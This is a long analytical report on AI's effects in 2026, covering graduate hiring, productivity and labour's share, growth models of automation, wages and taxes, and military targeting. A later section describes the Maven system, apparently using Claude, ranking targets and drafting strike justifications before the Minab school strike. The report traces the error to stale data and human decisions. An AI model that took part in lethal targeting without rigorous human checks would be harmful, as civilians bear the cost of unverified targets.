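Employment in an occupation can fall without anyone becoming unemployed. If a graduate can't find work as a junior programmer and takes a restaurant job, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but a household survey counts the graduate as employed. A graduate who goes back to university is no longer in the group Fairlie and Wu studied. Moder and Pommer cite an Anthropic study that found no significant rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, which they think could mean that workers are moving between jobs.

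The data sources also cover different people. The dashboard follows 25,000 firms that used ADP for five years running and employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. Its data are detailed and quick, but they leave out firms that opened or closed, and ADP's customers don't represent American employers as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found larger gaps in the ADP data than in national surveys, with the discrepancy mostly in education, health care and public administration. A household survey represents the country better but reaches far fewer recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate jobs but much weaker evidence against a slow decline.

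Education also complicates the comparison. If the job market for graduates was weak for a few years for reasons unrelated to AI, and exposed occupations employ more graduates, AI would appear to be the cause. Fairlie and Wu reduce this problem by comparing recent graduates with older ones, but they could miss harm that AI did to both groups.

Remote work is another rival explanation. Moder and Pommer cite Lambert and Schindler's finding that the occupations most exposed to generative AI were also the ones that shifted to working from home after the pandemic. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners they would have to train over video calls. The payroll gap remains after controlling for remote work, which counts against this explanation. However, Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work is available, so remote work may still play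 a part.

Together, the studies make it likely that employers have cut back on hiring beginners in some occupations exposed to AI, and that AI explains part of the decline since 2024. They provide little evidence that AI has already caused mass unemployment, among graduates or anyone else.

Employers' own statements suggest a larger effect. They cited AI in 116,175 job cuts announced in the United States from January to August 2026, about 22% of all announced cuts, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026). But American employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month, so the cuts blamed on AI equal roughly 1% of layoffs in that period. A company may also prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. The payments company Block announced in February that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, and its chief executive said AI let smaller teams do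 more. Meta planned to build much smaller teams around AI but then scaled back parts of the plan, partly because of concerns about reliability and productivity.

Economists at the European Central Bank found that AI's overall effect on employment was positive, according to eNCA's *AI not hitting European jobs for now*. Firms that invested in AI to cut jobs did cut them, but only 15% of the firms using AI gave lower labour costs as a reason. A survey of firms that use AI can't establish its effect on a whole country, because firms that hire more people after adopting it may be taking customers from rivals that then shrink.

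Researchers at the job site Indeed found that advertised pay in occupations exposed to AI had gained a 5.7% premium since ChatGPT's release, after accounting for changes in the mix of occupations. The premium fell to 2.4% when they compared pay for the same job titles over time and controlled for seniority. It was much smaller for entry-level jobs than for senior ones, which fits the age pattern.

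### Productivity and labour's share of output

If AI were making the whole economy more productive, output per hour of work should be rising faster. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in the American nonfarm business sector, which covers most private firms, rose at an annualised rate of 3.6%, according to preliminary official figures in The Tribune (2026). On the same basis, output rose 3.7% and hours worked rose 0.1%. An annualised rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so productivity rose about 0.9% during the quarter.

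Quarterly productivity figures often swing widely, according to Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity*, and yearly figures are steadier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) compares the third quarter with the same quarter of 2025.

Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 but close to the long-run average. Earlier in the year, when the figure for the recent period was 2.1%, it matched the average since 1947, according to Quartz (2026). The recent period also began three years before ChatGPT, and Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) attributes part of its growth to recovery from a slump around 2022, when firms hired so fast that output per hour fell. AI may have contributed, but the growth so far can be explained without it.

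Labour's share of output, the part that goes to workers as wages and benefits, was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than the value of what workers produce in an hour. Hourly pay rose 2.9% that quarter, while productivity rose 3.6%. Most of the long-run decline came before generative AI, so the record low is not in itself a sign that machines have begun replacing people. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) traces the share from 66.2% at the end of 1960. It has been between 54% and 57% for most of the time since 2010, so about nine of the thirteen points were lost before ChatGPT existed.

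The economist Ray Perryman notes in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026) that labour's share of output has fallen unusually steeply since the start of 2025. AI may have caused some of the fall without any worker losing a job. Labour's share is a percentage of gross output, part of which pays for replacing worn-out equipment. Computers and software age quickly, so a firm that buys many AI chips has to set aside more of its income for depreciation, and its workers' share falls even if their pay does not.

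Workers' share of all income generated in the American economy, a broader measure, has also reached a historic low. Wages and benefits made up 49.6% of that income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). Elise Gould, an economist at the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, blames workers' weak bargaining power. Weak bargaining power would reduce workers' share even without AI, but AI could weaken it further if employers can credibly threaten to automate.

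### Building AI and using it

AI adds to gross domestic product (GDP) before anyone uses it, because GDP counts the construction of data centres as investment. Construction adds the same amount to that year's GDP whether or not the data centre is later used. GDP excludes imports because they are produced abroad. If an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, American GDP rises by $40 million, the value produced in the United States.

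In the third quarter of 2026 the American economy grew at an annualised 3.4%, and investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But the economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. The calculation does not separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses more domestic labour and materials.

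Economists at the Federal Reserve Board estimated that AI spending accounted for about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter, and would have added more without imports, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Rubinton and a co-author had earlier estimated that AI-related spending accounted for about 39% of American growth in the first nine months of 2025. Rubinton told ColoradoBiz that 39% was probably the maximum, because the total included computers, software and research unrelated to AI.

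Even these estimates leave out what the economy would have built instead. The economist Dean Baker argues in The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* that data centres are drawing construction workers and equipment away from other projects. Spending on other buildings has fallen since the start of 2025, and computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Baker also thinks that rising share prices have led richer households to spend more. This spending would also raise GDP, but it could reverse if investors came to expect less from AI.

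AI's first visible effect on the national economy came from building it, and the effect of using it is still hard to find in national statistics. If companies stopped building data centres in a downturn, the boost from construction would end at once, but an accountant who had learned to work faster with AI would probably go on doing so.

### Measurement, training and support

Better statistics would settle some of these disputes. The national accounts have no separate category for AI, so the Federal Reserve economists inferred its contribution from broader figures for investment and trade. Employment studies mostly rely on scores that estimate what AI could do in an occupation, and few link those scores to how employers have used it. A more useful survey would ask a representative sample of firms which tasks AI performs alone and which it only assists with, and would match the answers to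 each firm's hiring by age and occupation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its dashboard as a complement to this kind of representative data.

Governments should be wary of relying on the unemployment rate. In November 2026 the US rate fell to 4.0% even though employers shed 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by 178,000, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). The number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job also fell, and economists pointed to retirements and tighter immigration, so AI may not have been involved. But people who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed, so a slow decline in hiring could produce much the same unemployment rate.

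The shift away from beginners may also lead to a shortage of senior staff later. The former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm has asked where senior staff will come from if junior jobs disappear. If tacit knowledge comes from practice, someone has to pay for beginners to get that practice. A firm that does so risks losing the trained worker to a rival, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others. AI makes this worse if it does the routine work that used to cover part of the cost of employing a beginner. Governments could respond by subsidising apprenticeships or by making firms in an industry share the cost of training.

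The problem may not become severe. Fairlie and Wu note that AI could also lower the expertise people need to enter an occupation. The economist Casey Mulligan said that AI tools built for two federal offices had increased the demand for economists there. Rising pay for senior staff also gives firms a reason to train more beginners, although beginners may need a decade to become senior.

How much governments need to know about the cause of the fall in hiring before they act depends on the policy. A tax on automation would make little sense if the cause were high interest rates or remote work, but help with finding a first job, or a temporary wage subsidy for employers who hire beginners, would be useful whatever the cause. Redundancy pay and unemployment insurance mainly protect people who have lost a job, and American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent earnings.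 If AI harms young people mainly because employers never hire them, many of those harmed would not qualify.

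## When automation would speed up economic growth

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all spread through the economy in that time, but apparently none changed the long-run rate. The economist Charles Jones makes this point in a journal article that Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion.

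AI may therefore only keep growth at 2%, like earlier inventions that stopped it from slowing. Anyone who expects faster growth has to explain what would be different this time. Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, have built a model in which growth can speed up, and even explode, but only once machines do nearly everything.

### Output and its weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that producing anything takes many tasks, and that plenty of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. For example, a restaurant with a hundred cooks and one waiter serves few meals. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, so every task is essential. A task that stays slow is a weak link, which limits total output however fast the other tasks become.

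If all tasks are equally important, total output *Y* depends on the output of each task, *Y*ᵢ, as follows:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula raises each task's output to the power (σ−1)/σ, adds the results, and raises the sum to the power σ/(σ−1). When σ is below 1, the first power is negative, so a task with a huge output adds almost nothing to the sum, and the tasks with the smallest outputs largely determine the result.

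With σ = 0.5 both powers equal −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …)

Suppose a firm has ten equal tasks and ten workers, one on each task, and each worker produces 10 units. The firm's output is 1 divided by the sum of 1/(units produced) across the tasks. The sum is ten times 1/10, so output is 1. If AI then does five of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, those five terms drop to zero, the sum falls to 5/10, and output doubles to 2. If the five displaced workers join the other five, each remaining task has two workers and produces 20 units, so the sum falls to 5/20 and output reaches 4.

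If AI takes over nine of the ten tasks, output rises to 10 if only one worker does the remaining task, and to 100 if all ten workers do it. Moving the workers matters as much in this example as automating the tasks, so anything that stops people from changing occupation also holds back growth.

The results depend heavily on σ. If a share *β* of tasks becomes free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−β))^(σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay put and (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)) when they move. The table compares σ = 0.5 with σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use.

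| Tasks that become free | Workers | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.5) | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Stay put | 2 | 1.3 |
| Half | Move | 4 | 2.7 |
| 90% | Stay put | 10 | 2.7 |
| 90% | Move | 100 | 27 |

Output has a finite limit in every row because people still do some of the work. That limit disappears only when machines take over the last task.

### Why growth speeds up slowly

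Even the smaller numbers in the table overstate the effect of automation in a given decade, because they are calculated as if machines worked for free. A firm usually automates a task when a machine becomes slightly cheaper than a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the gap between their rates of improvement has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year across American private business since 1950. At that rate, a newly installed machine takes about 19 years to become twice as good relative to the worker it replaced.

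Firms also automate only a few tasks at a time. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, with firms automating about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra machines and labour do not explain) would have been lost. Steady growth therefore already depends on steadily removing weak links, and it speeds up only if firms remove them faster.

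The automation rate is the least reliable number in the model. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and to judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate were half as high, their minimum estimate of machines' advantage over workers would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The value of σ is uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because studies of how easily capital replaces labour find low values, and partly because the share of American business income going to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. A fall like this is expected when σ is low, since a task that becomes abundant also becomes cheap.

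Jones has nonetheless used several values in one year. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), slides he and Tonetti presented in January, used 0.5. At that value, free and unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 50%. At 0.3, it would raise GDP by about 19%. By July the paper used 0.2, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post by Bayesian Investor. In September Jones co-wrote another model that used 0.5 again.

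### Two simulations of the next decades

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to project future growth. New ideas improve machines, so firms automate more tasks and output rises. Part of the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers.

In the slower simulation, AI continues the pattern of past automation across private business. Growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless people must always do some essential tasks, the growth rate then rises without limit around 2060 and income in the model becomes infinite. No real economy could have infinite income, so this result means that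 nothing in the model stops the acceleration.

Later figures are slightly higher in the slow case and much higher in the fast one. In slides from May for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) put incomes in 2060 at 15% above trend if AI continues past trends. In the fast case, now called "Moore's Law everywhere", growth reaches 13% in 2040.

In the fast case, the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, a rate the American economy has not sustained since. It is therefore safer to read "around 2060" as about forty years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, which has not happened yet.

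Whether growth explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), which measures how strongly the loop feeds itself. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, if the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth settles at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth. In the slower simulation Φ is 0.95 and *n* is 1%, so growth heads for 19% a year, though it takes a very long time to get there. In January, with σ at 0.5, the same calculation gave a Φ of 1.40 and an eventual explosion. The two versions disagree completely about the distant future and hardly at all about the next few decades. In January incomes in 2060 were 19% above trend, compared with 13% in the March version.

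Jones and Tonetti also vary the end point of automation. In one run machines eventually do every task, in another people keep 3% of the tasks forever, and in a third the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In the slower simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

### The case for explosive growth

Several economists and AI researchers think growth could become far faster, and sooner. They include Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments in 2023, and Anton Korinek, who has written on the subject with Philip Trammell, Tom Davidson and others. Their argument depends on AI automating the production of both goods and ideas. They accept much of the weak-link argument but expect the weak links to disappear.

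An economy can use its output to build more machines, but it cannot produce more workers in the same way. As long as production needs both, each extra machine adds less than the one before because there are fewer people per machine. If machines can do every task, doubling the number of machines doubles output, and the economy can reinvest the extra output without diminishing returns.

Full automation alone would not produce very fast growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that an economy invests 20% of its output, that its capital is worth 2.5 years of output and that 5% of the capital wears out each year. On these assumptions, a fully automated economy would grow by 20/2.5 − 5 = 3% a year. To reach 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, machines would have to become so much better or cheaper that each dollar of capital produced about $1.75 a year instead of 40 cents, unless the economy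 invested a much larger share of its output.

Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that discoveries get harder to make, using estimates from a 2020 paper that Jones co-wrote. Growth still explodes in their fast case, because growing output funds enough research to more than offset the difficulty. The economist Basil Halperin explains in a set of slides how this can happen. If ideas come only from earlier ideas, growth explodes only when each discovery makes the next one easier. If research also uses machines that the economy can accumulate, there is a second feedback loop, in which new ideas raise output and some of that output is invested in more machines for research. Together, the two loops can be strong enough to make growth explode even when discoveries get harder.

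The outcome then depends on whether machines can take over all the tasks that growth requires. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but disputes the dates. The post predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and that growth will be at least 30% by 2040. It also argues that growth doesn't require automating some of the tasks people keep, such as professional sport, because an economy can build factories very quickly without doing so. This is a good point, but GDP includes sport and care as well as factories. If machines made factory goods very cheap, people would spend more of their income on whatever remained scarce, and measured growth would slow.

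The remaining premise is that no other shortage replaces the shortage of human labour as the limit on growth. AI cannot create land, as Conversable Economist notes, and physical goods need energy and materials. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the limits after 2030. Such limits would cap growth at some level, but that level need not be near 2%.

The record since 1870 supports sceptics of faster growth more than long-run history does. Davidson argued in 2021, in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, that growth has risen greatly over human history. Economists do not fully understand why, so 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another increase. This argument is sound, but it shows only that faster growth is possible and gives no reason to expect it in any particular decade.

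Investors are behaving as if they expect strong growth. The five largest cloud-computing companies spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes estimates of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. A model that tries to explain spending on this scale implies that average growth would rise from 2% to 7%. The companies could be wrong, as railway investors sometimes were. Each may also expect to win customers from the others, which would justify its spending even without a boom in the wider economy.

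### Is past automation a good guide?

The most important criticism of Jones and Tonetti is that they measured past automation, and AI may be different in kind. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that their model contains nothing specific to AI and that an economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. A combine harvester can only harvest grain, so automating other tasks required other inventions. A system that learns many tasks could remove many weak links at about the same time.

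Coey suggests several changes to the model. In the model, a single stock of knowledge improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where they could make more money. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI. Firms might employ "digital workers", software that does the work of people and can be multiplied through investment. And people and machines might do the hardest tasks together, so that better machines would make the people on those tasks more productive. Coey did not build a model with these features, and concedes that doing so is far harder than suggesting them.

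Bayesian Investor adds that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, before language models could have had much effect on them. The post cites METR's time horizons as evidence of a break with the past. The time horizons cover only work done on a computer, so they support the view that cognitive tasks will quickly stop being weak links, but they provide little evidence about nursing or wiring.

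Jones and Tonetti present their two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mix of them. The fast simulation already assumes a large break with the past, but it still assumes that machines take over tasks one after another along a smooth curve. If machines became able to do most physical work within a few years, neither simulation would describe the result. The disagreement over when automation would speed up growth depends largely on when capable, affordable robots will arrive, which can't be determined from economic history.

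Growth could also surge temporarily without an explosion. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models what would happen by 2030 if AI automated cognitive work at different speeds, with no rapid advance in robotics. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and growth reaches 15% a year. The growth comes from automating many tasks in a short time, while faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity. Once those tasks were automated, the economy would be richer but would grow at something like its old rate. The paper gives no probability for this scenario.

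They also omit some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model cannot produce an explosion, and they say it probably understates research effects. If growth reached 15% in 2030, a government could not tell from that figure alone whether it was a one-off gain or the start of an explosion.

The other two scenarios of Korinek and colleagues correspond to the two sides of an older debate. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, or less than 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and put the figure at 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over ten years. Both estimates date from a time when the best public models could do software tasks that take a person minutes. In the "modest" scenario, output is 1.6% higher in 2030, slightly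 above Acemoglu's estimate. In the "substantial" scenario, it is 8.3% higher, which is comparable to Aghion and Bunel's forecast but arrives much sooner. American productivity figures so far are compatible with either scenario.

Most economists forecast growth closer to these figures than to an explosion. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports a large survey of economists and AI experts about the American economy. Asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, they predicted growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. They presumably expect weak links or slow adoption to persist even with very capable AI.

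### Wages before and after the last task

Automation usually threatens particular workers long before it threatens wages in general. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones explains this with weak links inside a single job. Radiologists do more than read scans, so a machine that takes over part of the work makes the rest more valuable. Jones thinks automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise its pay. A self-driving car, by contrast, does essentially all of a taxi driver's job.

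The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. In the ten-task firm, the nine automated tasks are free and unlimited, so nobody earns anything from them. All the income goes to the people who do the last task, and their wages are a hundred times higher. In Jones and Tonetti's model run where people keep 3% of the tasks forever, the share of income going to the owners of machines eventually falls to zero, even though machines produce almost everything.

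Before that happens, owners of capital can receive most of the gains. Korinek and colleagues point out that machines take time to build, so when demand for them jumps, their owners earn more. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. If output without AI is set at 100 and labour's share would have stayed at 60%, workers' total pay is 59.4 (1.32 × 45) instead of 60, while capital owners' income is 72.6 instead of 40, an increase of more than 80%.

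Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than without AI, while pay in other occupations, such as construction, is 34% higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, because office workers cannot quickly become electricians. Over a longer period, in the standard models that Korinek and colleagues describe, firms build more machines until the return on them falls back to normal, and the gains then pass to wages.

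That recovery depends on people still being needed for something. If a machine can do an accountant's whole job for $5 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than that. When this holds for every job, no wage can stay above the cost of a machine that does the same work. Labour's share of income then falls towards zero, because adding machines can keep increasing output without workers.

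Wages need not collapse in absolute terms. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of full automation, the rent on a machine rises as fast as its productivity, so the cost of getting a machine to do an hour of human work stays about level. Wages then rise only as fast as people's own productivity, assumed to be 0.5% a year, while income per person grows without limit. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches a similar result from a different model, with explosive growth and stagnant long-run wages. Wages do worse in other models. For example, a policy paper by Anthropic cites a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which output doubles and wages collapse.

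Wages may therefore rise until shortly before they stop depending on how rich the economy is. High wages help cause this change, because they give firms a reason to automate the last tasks. A long period of good pay for electricians and nurses would not be evidence that their work was safe from automation.

### Ownership, taxes and lead times

If most income comes from machines, who receives it depends largely on who owns them. The experts surveyed in the Marginal Revolution report expected that rapid AI progress would leave the richest 10% of Americans with 80% of all wealth by 2050, the highest share since 1939. Governments can change that outcome by taxing capital income or spreading the ownership of capital.

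Governments will need new revenue if labour's share of income falls. Suppose a government takes a quarter of all wages in tax. If labour's share drops from 60% to 45%, its revenue from wages falls from 15% of GDP to 11.25%, just as more people are claiming unemployment benefits. To make up the difference from capital, it would have to take about 7% of capital income on top of its existing taxes. That is feasible, and Jones argues that a world transformed by AI would have an enormous amount of income to redistribute. Taxes on consumption would also work, since the owners of machines would pay them when they spend their income.

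Timing affects which tax does the least harm. While people still do essential tasks, more machines make their work more valuable, so a heavy tax on building machines would hold back wages. After full automation, this harm largely disappears because extra machines no longer raise wages. A tax on the income from AI chips or data centres would therefore be a poor choice early on and a much better one later. A country acting alone would also risk driving data centres abroad, and countries would take years to negotiate minimum rates.

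A legislature can raise or extend unemployment benefits within months because the offices that pay them already exist. Korinek and colleagues also mention retraining and new forms of income support, which take longer because a country has to find teachers and decide who qualifies. Training an electrician takes years, so a programme that began when office workers lost their jobs would produce few electricians in time for the extreme scenario.

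Public ownership is the slowest option. If a government put 1% of GDP a year into a fund that held shares in companies, and the returns exceeded economic growth by three points a year, the fund would be worth about 27% of GDP after twenty years. Paying out 4% of its value annually would give citizens roughly 1% of GDP a year. In the extreme scenario, labour's share falls by 15% of GDP in four years, so the fund could not replace lost wages that quickly. It would be more useful if the transition took decades, and it would do little harm if the transition never came, because citizens would still own the shares. A government that waited to learn from growth figures which future it faced could lose most of those decades, since the paths in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation look the same until late in the century.

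## Military use today and lasting change in military power

AI's effect on the American economy is unclear from the 2026 statistics, but its effect on American targeting is plain. On 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets that AI software had helped to propose and rank. This looks like evidence that AI changes war before it changes the economy, though how strong the evidence is depends on what counts as changing war.

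AI can speed up an existing task. For example, a planning officer might get a list of proposed targets in minutes instead of hours and use it as officers always have. AI can also let a weapon select its own target, without a person making the final decision to attack. Finally, it can change how armed forces and their industries work, including what they buy, whom they recruit and what their factories can build. An army could do any one of these without the others.

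Militaries already use faster targeting on a large scale. They also use weapons that select their own targets, mostly for narrow jobs. The Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since about 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without an order for each shot. Missiles are relatively easy to identify because few other things over the sea move like them. Identifying targets from a drone over a battlefield is harder, because the drone must distinguish a tank from a tractor and a fighting soldier from one who is surrendering.

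Ukrainian companies have publicly gone furthest in using AI weapons. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them against Russia, said that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* summarises NPR reporting that people still control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza remotely. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots warns that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons technology. Both can be true, since a pilot might fly a drone most of the way and then let it steer itself. Partly autonomous weapons are clearly in use, but there is little public evidence that weapons which hunt people without any human decision are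 common.

Military reorganisation has barely begun. The Pentagon plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027, but support in Congress is doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### Maven and the first day of the war

Palantir's Maven software uses more than 150 kinds of data to propose targets, recommend weapons and assemble strike plans. Military Times reported that Claude, the Anthropic model inside Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Maven produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the war.

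In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who said Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. This time saving is better evidence of AI's contribution than the number of targets, because a large air force can attack a thousand targets in a day without AI if it has enough staff and planning time.

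### What investigators know about Minab

Physical details of the school in Minab are public. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school also had its own website.

Most of the other details come from officials who described the unpublished investigation anonymously. They said the site still had an old label as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day. One analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. The error was therefore in the data before any AI processed it, and a planner working by hand from the same database would have started with it too.

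AI's part in the failure to catch the error is disputed. Officials said some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag stale information. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data, and people familiar with its contracts said the government has primary responsibility for data quality. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. That doesn't contradict the investigators, because trusting software to do a check nobody asked it to do is a human mistake.

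Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it has already caught some anomalies. Such a check was apparently possible, but in February Maven either lacked it or had a weaker version.

Other causes had nothing to do with AI. The administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time for finalising targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. These reviews were optional but had become routine, and officials do not know whether a reviewer would have raised concerns.

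A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes at Minab and in a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people. The finding is not binding, as Hindustan Times notes, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school.

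It is not known what Claude did with the Minab entry. Pentagon data indicate that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but officials traced the Minab error to an old label in a database, and there is no sign that the software misread an image.

### How electricity changed armed forces

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity, whereas military writers often compare it with a single weapon, such as the nuclear bomb. The paper uses the electrification of warfare, from the mid-nineteenth century to the Second World War, to predict AI's effects.

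Electricity affected warfare in many ways. The French used searchlights when the Prussians besieged Paris in 1870, and armies coordinated mass mobilisation by telegraph. On the dreadnought battleships of the early twentieth century, electrical instruments let one officer aim and fire all the heavy guns together. Contemporaries mostly expected different effects. Popular magazines predicted electric rays that would destroy whole armies, while Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor who was enthusiastic about electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

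Electricity also changed war through factories. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919, which made mass production easier. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and by its end British factories were building 30,000 a year.

These effects came late. Ding and Dafoe trace two electrical innovations through different services:

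| Use of electricity | First military version | First use in war | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio at sea | 1900 | 1904–05 | 1914, in the British navy |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938, in the German air force |
| Electric firing of ships' guns | Early 1870s | First World War | 1914, in half the British battle fleet |
| Electric firing of army guns | 1950s | 1960s, in Vietnam | 1960s |

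The delay came largely from people and organisations. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Armies also needed electricians, but Britain did not create a corps to maintain electrical and mechanical equipment until 1942. By May 1945 the corps had 158,000 members.

Ding and Dafoe's most original claim is that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. They call this the industrial dependency hypothesis and test it on Britain and Russia. Russia's military tried hard to electrify, training scientists, building advanced electric mines and pioneering radio jamming in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical company of its own, and the First World War cut off the foreign parts it needed. At Tannenberg in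 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. Russian forces lacked the skills to encrypt their radio messages, so the Germans could learn their marching orders, and 100,000 Russians were taken prisoner.

Russia could simply have been poor or badly organised. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which needed only a narrow set of skills. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some as good as any abroad. The comparison supports the hypothesis, but Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that it is a single case. Russia's dependence on German submarine engines also weakens the comparison slightly.

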